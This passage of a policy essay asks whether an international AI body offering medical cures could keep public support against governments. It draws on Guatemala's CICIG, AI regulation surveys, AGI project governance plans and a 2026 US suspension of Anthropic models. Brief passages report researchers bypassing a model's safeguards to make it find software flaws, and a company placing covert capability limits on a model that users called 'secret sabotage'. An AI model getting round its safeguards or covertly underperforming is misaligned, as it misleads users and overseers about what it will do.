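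Jimmy Morales, a television comedian with almost no political record, won the election that followed with the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief". He promised to keep CICIG and extended its mandate to September 2019. CICIG and the prosecutors then brought a fraud case against Morales's son and brother, and in August 2017 they asked for his own immunity to be lifted so that they could investigate his party's campaign money. Two days later Morales ordered the expulsion of CICIG's head, the Colombian lawyer Iván Velásquez. The Constitutional Court blocked the order, and congress voted to protect Morales's immunity.

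A year later Morales announced, with army and police officers standing behind him, that he would not renew the mandate. He barred Velásquez, who was abroad, from returning, and the government kept him out even after the Constitutional Court ruled against the ban. In January 2019 the government declared the agreement with the UN over and gave the foreign staff 24 hours to leave. The Court suspended that decision too, so CICIG continued in a reduced form until its mandate ran out on 3 September.

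Polls in CICIG's last years usually put its support at around 70 percent, far above Morales's own. But Guatemalan presidents may serve only one term, so Morales could not run again, and he had a strong personal reason to end the investigations. Many members of congress were also under suspicion and feared CICIG more than they feared voters. Business leaders who had welcomed CICIG's early work turned against it when it began to investigate illegal campaign donations. The protests of 2017 and 2018 were smaller than those of 2015, perhaps because people unite more easily against a corrupt leader than in defence of an institution.

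American support had also weakened. The United States had been CICIG's most important backer and had pressed Pérez Molina to keep it. But in 2018 Senator Marco Rubio held up $6 million of its funding, and the Trump administration reacted mildly when Morales ended the mandate. Morales had just followed the administration in moving his country's embassy to Jerusalem. Foreign governments had therefore supplied some of the pressure that seemed in 2015 to come from protesters.

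In the 2019 election, the authorities kept Thelma Aldana, the former attorney general who had worked closely with CICIG, off the ballot. The winner, Alejandro Giammattei, had spent months in jail because of an earlier CICIG case and did not want to bring CICIG back. Public support for fighting corruption lasted longer than CICIG, which had done the most to build it. In 2023 voters chose Bernardo Arévalo, whose party had grown out of the 2015 protests, but he did not promise to restore CICIG. By then dozens of the prosecutors and judges who had worked on its cases had fled the country.

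### Democracies and autocracies

Guatemala was a flawed democracy, and Hungary under Orbán had competitive but unfair elections. In a full autocracy, public support is generally less likely to change what the government does. Nobody can vote the ruler out, judges seldom order ministers to do anything, and the police can break up a patients' movement before it grows. The ruler can also prevent people from learning who supplies the medicine. Polls are harder to interpret because respondents may be afraid to answer honestly. A minister who sees a high approval rating for a foreign agency may also treat it as a security problem.

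Dellmuth and Tallberg nevertheless think that autocracies may also have reason to respond to public opinion, because rulers are safer when people are content. China gave up its strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022, within two weeks of protests in several cities, although the virus was already spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering. The WHO's director-general had called the policy unsustainable that May, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. The protests may have hastened the change, but the WHO had no part in organizing them and could not even reach the Chinese public.

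A ruler who does not depend on votes may care little if people lose services, as Sudan's government showed in 2009. When the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir over crimes in Darfur, the government expelled 13 foreign aid groups within hours. The UN estimated that this put medical care for 1.5 million people at risk. Most of them lived in a region that Bashir's forces had been attacking, so he had already lost their support. A few of the charities negotiated their return that summer under new names and logos.

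## What do people in different countries want from international control of AI?

People would presumably defend an international AI body against their own government only if they wanted some international control of AI. Surveys suggest that many people want this, but only mildly, and that support is weakest in the United States and China, whose governments could most easily prevent such control.

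### Choosing between rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment that the polling company Dynata carried out in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, as in the conjoint experiment on fictional organizations.

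The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a proposal.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | +7.0 |
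| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Overall, safety mattered about four times as much to people as making the rules international. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated proposals with international rules only 0.06 points higher than those with national rules. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the scale, so most people would probably accept national rules too.

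The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because the dangers of military AI more obviously cross borders. They did not ask about medicine, where an international AI body might hope to win public support.

Many respondents may not have had a firm view beforehand. They saw the three topics in random order, and their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger on the third topic they saw than on the first, a difference almost as large as the average preference.

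In the survey, people with more confidence in the UN preferred international rules only slightly more than others did. The preference was more closely related to whether people thought their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference for them.

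Trust in one's own government was almost unrelated to this willingness to give up sovereignty (correlation 0.01). An international AI body therefore could not assume that people who distrust their government would welcome it. But the figure combines data from seven very different countries, and opposite patterns in different countries could cancel out.

### American and Chinese opinion

The United States and China have the leading AI companies and much of the world's computing power. An international AI body could manage without most other countries, but if either of these two refused to join, the body would have a powerful competitor it did not control. American and Chinese opinion therefore matters more to such a body than opinion elsewhere.

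Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so a president could reject or join international rules without defying public opinion. They do care what the rules are for. If the effects in the table are added up, Americans would choose safety-first rules made by governments about 60 percent of the time, whether the rules were national or international. They would choose national rules written by firms to promote innovation only about 40 percent of the time, and Lundgren and Tallberg consider that combination close to the US government's own approach. An AI body would therefore do better to present itself to Americans as a way to make AI safe than as an international project.

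Chinese respondents preferred national rules, but not strongly. By the same calculation, they would choose safety-first government rules 58 percent of the time if the rules were national and 54 percent if international. Their strongest preference was for government authority over company authority. This suggests that they might accept an AI body their government had joined more readily than one that defied it, although the survey did not ask about that choice. Respondents in an autocracy may also think it safer to choose the national option.

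The questionnaire described international regulation as rules that many countries agree on. Respondents who preferred it were therefore choosing rules made with member states' consent, not an organization that overrules governments.

### Trust in particular regulators

People may have firmer views about regulators they know. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) report whether people trusted particular governments, and the EU, to regulate AI effectively. The survey covered 25 countries but not China.

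| Regulator | Trust (median country) | Do not trust (median country) | Trust among Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

People trusted the EU to regulate AI almost as much as they trusted their own countries, even in the United States. This is encouraging for international regulation, but the EU is unusual because it already has an AI law, which its member governments approved. It is also easier for people to trust the EU when its rules don't apply to them. Even so, trust in the EU was slightly higher in its member countries, with a median of 54 percent, than elsewhere, with 48 percent.

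Only 22 percent of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI, while about 40 percent trusted the EU. In Germany and the Netherlands, around 70 percent trusted the EU, and about two-thirds or more also trusted their own country. More Greeks might therefore trust an international AI body than trust their own government, even if the body has less support in Greece than in Germany.

Trust in AI regulators varies with party loyalty, as do views of other international organizations. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In Germany, 43 percent of people who favoured the far-right AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of other Germans.

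People who were worried about AI also tended to trust its potential regulators less. In Greece, 62 percent of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with only 30 percent of those who were mainly concerned. An AI body that promised to control a dangerous technology might therefore have the most trouble convincing the people who worry about it most.

Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI varies with the question asked. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, as summarized by dev.ua, reports that 31 percent trust it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and far below the average of 54 percent. In Pew's survey, 44 percent trusted it to regulate AI effectively.

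### Who should run the most capable systems?

An AI body that built or operated advanced AI would do more than regulate it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) come closer to measuring trust in such a body. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

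The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a public-private or a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues reasonably read this as support for cooperation, but a public-private partnership could be entirely American, and a multinational one could range from a few close allies to a body that includes China.

The same respondents cared about national competition. On a scale up to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at least 6. Greater concern about China made people more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while people who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. A president who opposed an AI body could appeal to concern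 about China, and the body's defenders could appeal to concern about monitoring.

In 2019, long before most people had used a chatbot, the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a survey that asked Americans separately whom they trusted to build AI and whom they trusted to manage it. GotchaMobi's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces their summary, shows that the choices included NATO and CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments run jointly. Americans had the most confidence in the US military and universities to build AI. To manage it, they trusted technology companies and non-governmental organizations more than the government. These results suggest that people may want one institution to build AI and another to supervise it, so an AI body that did both might need to win public trust separately for each role.

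Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found majorities in favour of multilateral cooperation in developing AI. That seems at odds with Americans' indifference in the seven-country experiment, probably because people find cooperation more attractive when a pollster asks about it alone than when they have to weigh it against national rules.

### Speed, danger and the hope of cures

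Many Americans would like AI development to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five 2026 polls by Fox News, CBS News/YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist/YouGov.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI use is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
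| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The question wording probably explains much of the gap between 55 and 77 percent. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to slow down and a point at which development could resume, while CBS gave neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 73 percent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

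In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Voters who are unhappy with the government's AI policy may therefore see little point in switching parties over it.

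Public concern had not changed that policy by October. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Hendrix's figures, fewer than half of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, which may help explain why this was politically possible.

Other Western countries are also divided. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most people in six countries see AI as a threat to humanity") reports on a Politico poll in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 45 and 51 percent wanted to slow AI development, while 31 to 40 percent wanted more powerful models for the benefits they might bring.

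Feelings about AI are more favourable across a wider range of countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general.

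Medical breakthroughs would be the most promising benefit for an international AI body to offer. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by the AI company Anthropic, the most common hope for AI was that it would cure diseases, chosen by 48 percent. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make the key decisions about AI. An international body could try to offer the cures without the companies, but people who distrust the companies would not necessarily trust it. Americans who want slower development might also object if the body built more powerful systems to find cures faster.

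Some people doubt that the benefits would spread fairly. In a June survey of 3,488 Americans, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. An AI body could address that worry by sharing its treatments, but taxpayers in richer countries might then ask why they should pay for them.

### A question that would measure divided loyalty

None of these surveys had people choose between an international AI body and their own government. *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Hope and Damluji, 2026) comes closest to the issue of power over governments. It reports an Ipsos survey of more than 22,000 people in 31 countries on whether international institutions should be able to enforce solutions to problems such as environmental damage. Agreement rose in 2026 in nearly all the countries. But people who agreed may have been thinking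 of enforcement against other countries, and the question mentioned neither AI nor a government that refuses.

A better question would describe the conflict directly. For example:

> An international organization has used AI to develop a treatment that hospitals in your country now provide. Your government has decided to leave the organization and end the treatment. Should the organization respect that decision or keep supplying the treatment to patients who want it?

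Researchers could randomly vary the details. Some respondents would learn that no one else can supply the treatment, and others that a private company sells something similar. The government's reason could be cost, privacy or national security, and the country could have a vote in the organization or none. A comparison group would read about a national health agency instead, which would show how much of the support was for the treatment and how much for the organization. The survey should also record whether respondents support the governing party.

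A second experiment could show people pairs of invented election candidates who differ on taxes, immigration and whether to stay in the AI body, and ask which one they would vote for. If promising to stay gained a candidate 3 percentage points and promising a tax cut gained 10, a government could leave the body, cut taxes and probably still gain votes overall.

In China, where people might be afraid to oppose the government openly, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus one saying that the organization should continue despite the government's decision. Respondents would report only how many statements they agreed with, so no one would have to admit agreeing with the sensitive one. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of people would agree with the sensitive statement.

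## Could an AI body that delivered medical breakthroughs outweigh its member governments?

No AI body exists yet, but researchers have published detailed plans for one. The plans differ on who should own it and who should vote, though none would let ordinary people overrule a government.

### Who would have a vote?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do practically every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The project's founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

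Each country's votes would depend on how much of the organization it owned. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, and 10 percent would go to countries that obey the organization's limits on training AI. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Companies and individuals could buy some of it and collect a share of the profits, but they could not vote.

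Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with at least 52 percent of the votes, could take them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a system or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other owners could not reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so it could block any major decision, including the release of a system that designs medicines, however much people in the other countries wanted it.

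The United States would find it harder to pass a major decision. With all eight other founders it would have 67 percent, just over the required two-thirds. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is enough by itself. Even then, six of the nine founders would have to agree. Forethought admits that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept much less control.

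The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, sets out a European plan in *Building CERN for AI*, named after the physics laboratory. Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and keep final control. CFG reasons that politicians would try to influence such an institution anyway, so it is better for them to do so openly. Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of both the full members and the founders, with the exact threshold to be negotiated.

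Citizens would get progress reports and safety assessments, which add to throughput legitimacy. They could also hold their own country's representative responsible for the institution's strategy. Most would never deal with the institution directly, because it would normally publish its AI models or license them to companies. It would run a service for the public only when a model was too dangerous to hand over.

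The philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan gives individuals the largest role. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests letting people all over the world buy shares in the company or companies that develop AGI. Some shares might carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000. At those rates, one person with a single 1,000-vote share would outvote 999 people with a one-vote share each.

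Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the alternative is. On a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything, worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. By this measure, share ownership is less unequal than American nationalization, though both are extremely unequal.

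Shareholders could not overrule a government. The company's home country could still block a product or halt development, and every other country could keep the company's products out. But the plan's broad share ownership could partly substitute for governments' goodwill. If politicians, pension funds and foreign states all own shares, they have a reason to resist a government seizing the company, because they would lose money. Patients' gratitude would add little to this protection.

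### Why people might fight for an AI body

An AI body could nevertheless have advantages that no earlier international organization had. Its benefits could be much larger, and curing someone's illness is more personal than preventing an epidemic. The benefits could also keep coming. If the body produced a new treatment every few months, most families would eventually include someone who had needed one.

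Daily use might matter even more. The systems that design drugs could also answer a parent's question about a fever at three in the morning, help with homework and explain a letter from the tax office. People who used the service every day would know about it without a publicity campaign, and they would see the AI body's name on the screen, with no mayor sharing the credit.

The AI body could also write to its users without going through a journalist or a minister. People discount an organization's praise of itself, but they could check a notice that the service will end on 1 March because the government is leaving. The users would live in every electoral district. The United States has funded Gavi while cutting off the WHO, but a government leaving the AI body could not calm users by paying another provider if nobody else had AI as capable.

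That is a strong case, but it treats cures and daily services as one benefit when they have different weaknesses. A government that leaves can often keep the cure. Once chemists know a molecule, any competent factory can make it, and world trade rules let a government license production without the patent holder's agreement. Brazil did this in 2007 with Merck's HIV drug efavirenz and imported cheaper copies from India. A complex treatment such as a cell therapy would be harder to copy.

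A daily service such as an AI assistant runs on the AI body's own computers, so a member state that leaves could lose it. But users there can switch to another assistant the same afternoon. The new one may be worse, but many people will not care when they need help with homework or tax letters.

### From a computer to a patient

AI has not yet produced the cure on which the argument depends. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Even zasocitinib may not count as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and nobody has settled how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify.

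Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to the label because AI helped choose its target in the body as well as design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell slightly in those on a placebo. Two other AI candidates failed in early trials. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) looks to the most closely watched drugs for evidence of how well the approach works.

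Most drugs fail on the way to approval. The tracker gives these figures for drugs in general:

| Stage | People tested | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 (signs that it works) | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 (comparison with the alternative) | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

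Multiplying the shares gives a 6 to 7 percent chance that a drug entering phase 1 will get through phase 3. The three phases take roughly two to seven years, and the regulator's review comes after that. AI may improve the odds by proposing better molecules, but it can do less about the time because researchers still have to wait to see how patients respond. Even if an AI body designed a hundred promising drugs in its first month, it might have no proven treatments to show voters until after the next election.

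National authorities control most of the remaining steps. In the United States, the FDA decides whether to approve a drug. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses most new drugs and the Commission authorizes them, but each country decides what to pay for. In England, NICE, a government body, judges whether a drug is worth its price to the National Health Service. Then a doctor prescribes it, a pharmacist hands it over, and the box usually carries the manufacturer's name.

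A hostile government can therefore obstruct the AI body without expelling it. The country's regulator can ask for another trial, or its health service can decide that a drug costs too much. Both often happen for good reasons, so voters would struggle to tell an honest decision from a political one.

Patients can sometimes change such decisions. NICE rejected Orkambi, a drug for cystic fibrosis, in 2016, and families campaigned for more than three years until the health service agreed a price with the manufacturer, Vertex, in October 2019. But many campaigners were as angry with Vertex about the price as with the government, and their campaign gave the company no say in British health policy.

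### One cure and 100 voters

An example with invented numbers shows how a cure might or might not win votes. A government wants to take its country out of the AI body, and the opposition promises to keep it in. Of 100 voters, 52 support the governing party and 48 support the opposition.

Sixty of the 100 voters hear of a new cure. Half of those, or 30, credit the AI body, while the rest credit a drug company, their doctors or the health ministry. Four in ten of the 30, or 12, gain confidence in the AI body and keep that confidence through the government's campaign against it. One in ten of the 12 switches from the governing party to the opposition, which moves 1.2 votes, and the government still wins by 50.8 to 49.2.

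These assumptions already favor the AI body. Four in ten may be too many, because a sentence about effectiveness raised confidence by only 0.368 points on a ten-point scale. About half of the 12 would have voted for the opposition anyway, so 1.2 votes would move only if one in five of the government's own supporters in that group abandoned it.

The table shows what happens when one step goes as well as possible and the others stay the same. The last two rows change the assumptions in other ways.

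| Assumption | Hear of the cure | Credit the AI body | Gain lasting confidence | Switch to the opposition | Result (government–opposition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 12 | 1.2 | 50.8–49.2 |
| Everyone hears | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.0 | 50.0–50.0 |
| Everyone who hears credits the AI body | 60 | 60 | 24 | 2.4 | 49.6–50.4 |
| Everyone who credits it gains confidence | 60 | 30 | 30 | 3.0 | 49.0–51.0 |
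| Every government supporter who gains confidence switches | 60 | 30 | 12 | 6.2 | 45.8–54.2 |
| The health ministry takes most of the credit | 60 | 12 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 51.5–48.5 |
| People also use the AI body's services daily | 95 | 76 | 45.6 | 9.1 | 42.9–57.1 |

The four shares multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the number of votes that change. The share who switch their vote can rise the furthest. It could grow fivefold before every government supporter in the group had switched, whereas publicity cannot double the number of people who hear of the cure. The decision to switch therefore matters most, but the AI body has the least influence over it because it depends on what else is at stake in the election.

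The row for daily use assumes that 80 percent of those who hear of the AI body's work credit it, 60 percent of those gain lasting confidence, and 20 percent of those switch. No government with a four-point lead could survive that. But nearly four in ten of the government's supporters among the confident would have to abandon their party over this one issue. That might be possible in a country where people relied on the service for most of their medical advice, but no earlier organization on record has had an effect close to that size.

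A few voters who care a lot can have nearly as much effect as many who care a little. Suppose 2 of the 100 voters take the drug or live with someone who does, and one of them supports the government. If that person switches, the opposition gains about one vote, almost as many as the whole chain produced at the starting point. A drug that a few people cannot live without may therefore protect the AI body better than one that helps everyone slightly.

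The table also leaves out any voters who switch to the government because they admire it for standing up to a foreign organization. If 2 of the opposition's 48 supporters did so, the AI body's gain of 1.2 votes would become a net loss of 0.8.

### Eighteen days in June

An election can punish a government only after it has acted, and a government can act on an AI system in an evening. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

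On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and said the letter had not explained the security concern in any detail.

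Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Some people doubt that the bypass was the real reason for the order. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports one theory that the White House was angry because Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, and another that the order continued a quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models.

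Users complained about losing access. A reviewer wrote in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a promising project had stopped because the older models were much less accurate. A petition, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, asked the government to rescind the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments also lost access, and that many had been relying on Mythos to look for security flaws.

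The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

There is little sign that the users achieved this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the restoration to a new safety filter, tuned to block the technique that Amazon had found, and a Commerce Department centre's review of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same filter and tests, and promises to give officials earlier access to new models and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint work. It mentions users mainly to thank them for their patience. Business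 worries may have mattered more. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off.

The same users had much more success against Anthropic. The company had put hidden limits on what Fable 5 could do, but retreated the day after the launch, when researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In July it planned to make subscribers pay extra for the model, then extended their access after an online backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Anthropic needs its customers' money, but the Commerce Department does not, and many of the people the department had cut off were foreigners who could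 not vote in the United States.

This was a mild test of public loyalty. The models were three days old, so few people could have come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, and nobody lost a medical treatment. The company also obeyed the order while disputing the reasons for it, and did not try to turn its users against the government. People who had relied on an AI body for ten years would probably react more strongly.

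The government still came out of the dispute with more control than before. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing the most advanced models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, also describes it as licensing in practice, and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. The uncertainty about sharing would be serious for an AI body with half its data centres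 in the United States, as Forethought proposes.

An AI body could spread its computers across several countries so that no single government could switch them all off. Bostrom recommends this to make seizure harder. Forethought would also encrypt the AI system so that it could run only if two-thirds of the founders agreed, and give every founding country's leaders access to switches that shut down the data centres. These measures would help stop the United States, or anyone else, from seizing the system. They would not keep it running for patients against governments' wishes, because four of the nine founders could refuse to unlock it.

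### When a cure makes enemies

A successful medicine can make its provider unpopular if some people cannot get it. In December 2013 the FDA approved sofosbuvir, which cures most patients of hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver, when taken with other drugs. Gilead Sciences charged $84,000 for a 12-week course in the United States and about $900 in Egypt. Many American states paid for poor patients' treatment only if their livers were already badly damaged. The company faced protests, lawsuits and a Senate investigation while its drug was curing hundreds of thousands of people.

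An AI body might charge much less, but it would still have to decide who got medicine first when factories could not make enough. Patients elsewhere would resent it if member countries had priority because they had paid, while voters in those countries might feel cheated if the sickest people came first wherever they lived. Forethought's plan would add a harsher kind of exclusion, since countries that broke the rules on training AI would lose all AI-related trade. A patient in such a country might blame the government for breaking the rules or the AI body for withholding the medicine, and the government could use state television to shift blame to the AI body.

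An accident could do more damage than unequal access. In April 2016 the Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren with Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine made by the French company Sanofi. More than 800,000 children had received it by November 2017, when Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before. Parents blamed the vaccine for children's deaths, Congress held televised hearings, and the government later withdrew the vaccine's licence. Distrust spread to vaccines that had no such problem. In surveys, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2018.

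An AI body would be especially exposed to this kind of collapse because one system might have designed many of its medicines. If one drug proved dangerous, patients could reasonably wonder whether the others were too. Being well known would then hurt the AI body. In the example with 100 voters, it gains twice as many votes if everyone who hears of its cure knows where the cure came from. After an accident, the same knowledge would double the number of people who blamed it.

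A government that had long wanted to leave would also have a reason most voters could accept, and sometimes a good one. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe AI systems, provided they follow a fair and open legal process. In June 2026, the US government acted within three days of the launch after a single report of a weakness, which the company considered minor. A minister who could cite a patient's death could act just as fast, with far less fear of the next election.

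## Would public support justify acting without governments' consent?

An AI body could win a standoff with a government even if it had no right to defy that government. Suppose a minister orders the body's clinics to close, patients fill the streets, and the minister gives in. The protest shows that the clinics were popular and that the minister could be pressured, but it doesn't give a foreign organization the right to stay after an elected government has told it to leave.

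The body's right to stay after losing consent depends partly on what it does. Mailing pills to adults who ask for them breaks the country's law but imposes little on anyone else. If the body decides which patients get a scarce drug, charges hospitals a levy or tests a dangerous AI system, it is governing people, including those who voted for the minister.

### Authority based on results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives results more weight than most theorists do. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. Under its main test, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*, an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by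 not following them. For example, a hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive should obey a guide who knows the mountain.

Suppose a country has 10,000 doses of a new drug and everyone agrees that the doses should be used to save as many lives as possible. The health ministry's ranking of patients would save 6,000 people and the AI body's would save 8,000. Under Raz's test, the country should follow the AI body even if most people preferred the ministry, because popularity isn't part of the test. The director can therefore cite Raz when arguing from good results, but not when arguing that public support creates a right to stay.

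Under Raz's test, an organization may also have authority over one subject but not another, or over some states but not others. The AI body might have authority on drug safety in a country with a few overworked inspectors, but not in a country with a first-rate regulator. It would not gain authority over taxes in either country.

*The Service Conception* adds a second condition to the theory, that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. A computer might pick a better spouse for someone than that person would, but most people would still want to choose. Countries may have choices like that too, and whether to send every citizen's medical records to a foreign data centre could be one of them. A government can therefore accept Raz's theory and still refuse the AI body.

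Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also thinks that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. That may be enough legitimacy to set a standard on drug purity, but it is less clearly enough to defy a parliament.

### What a government's consent is worth

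A defender of the AI body can also argue that legitimacy doesn't depend on consent. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that states' consent cannot make an international institution legitimate, and that an institution can be legitimate without it.

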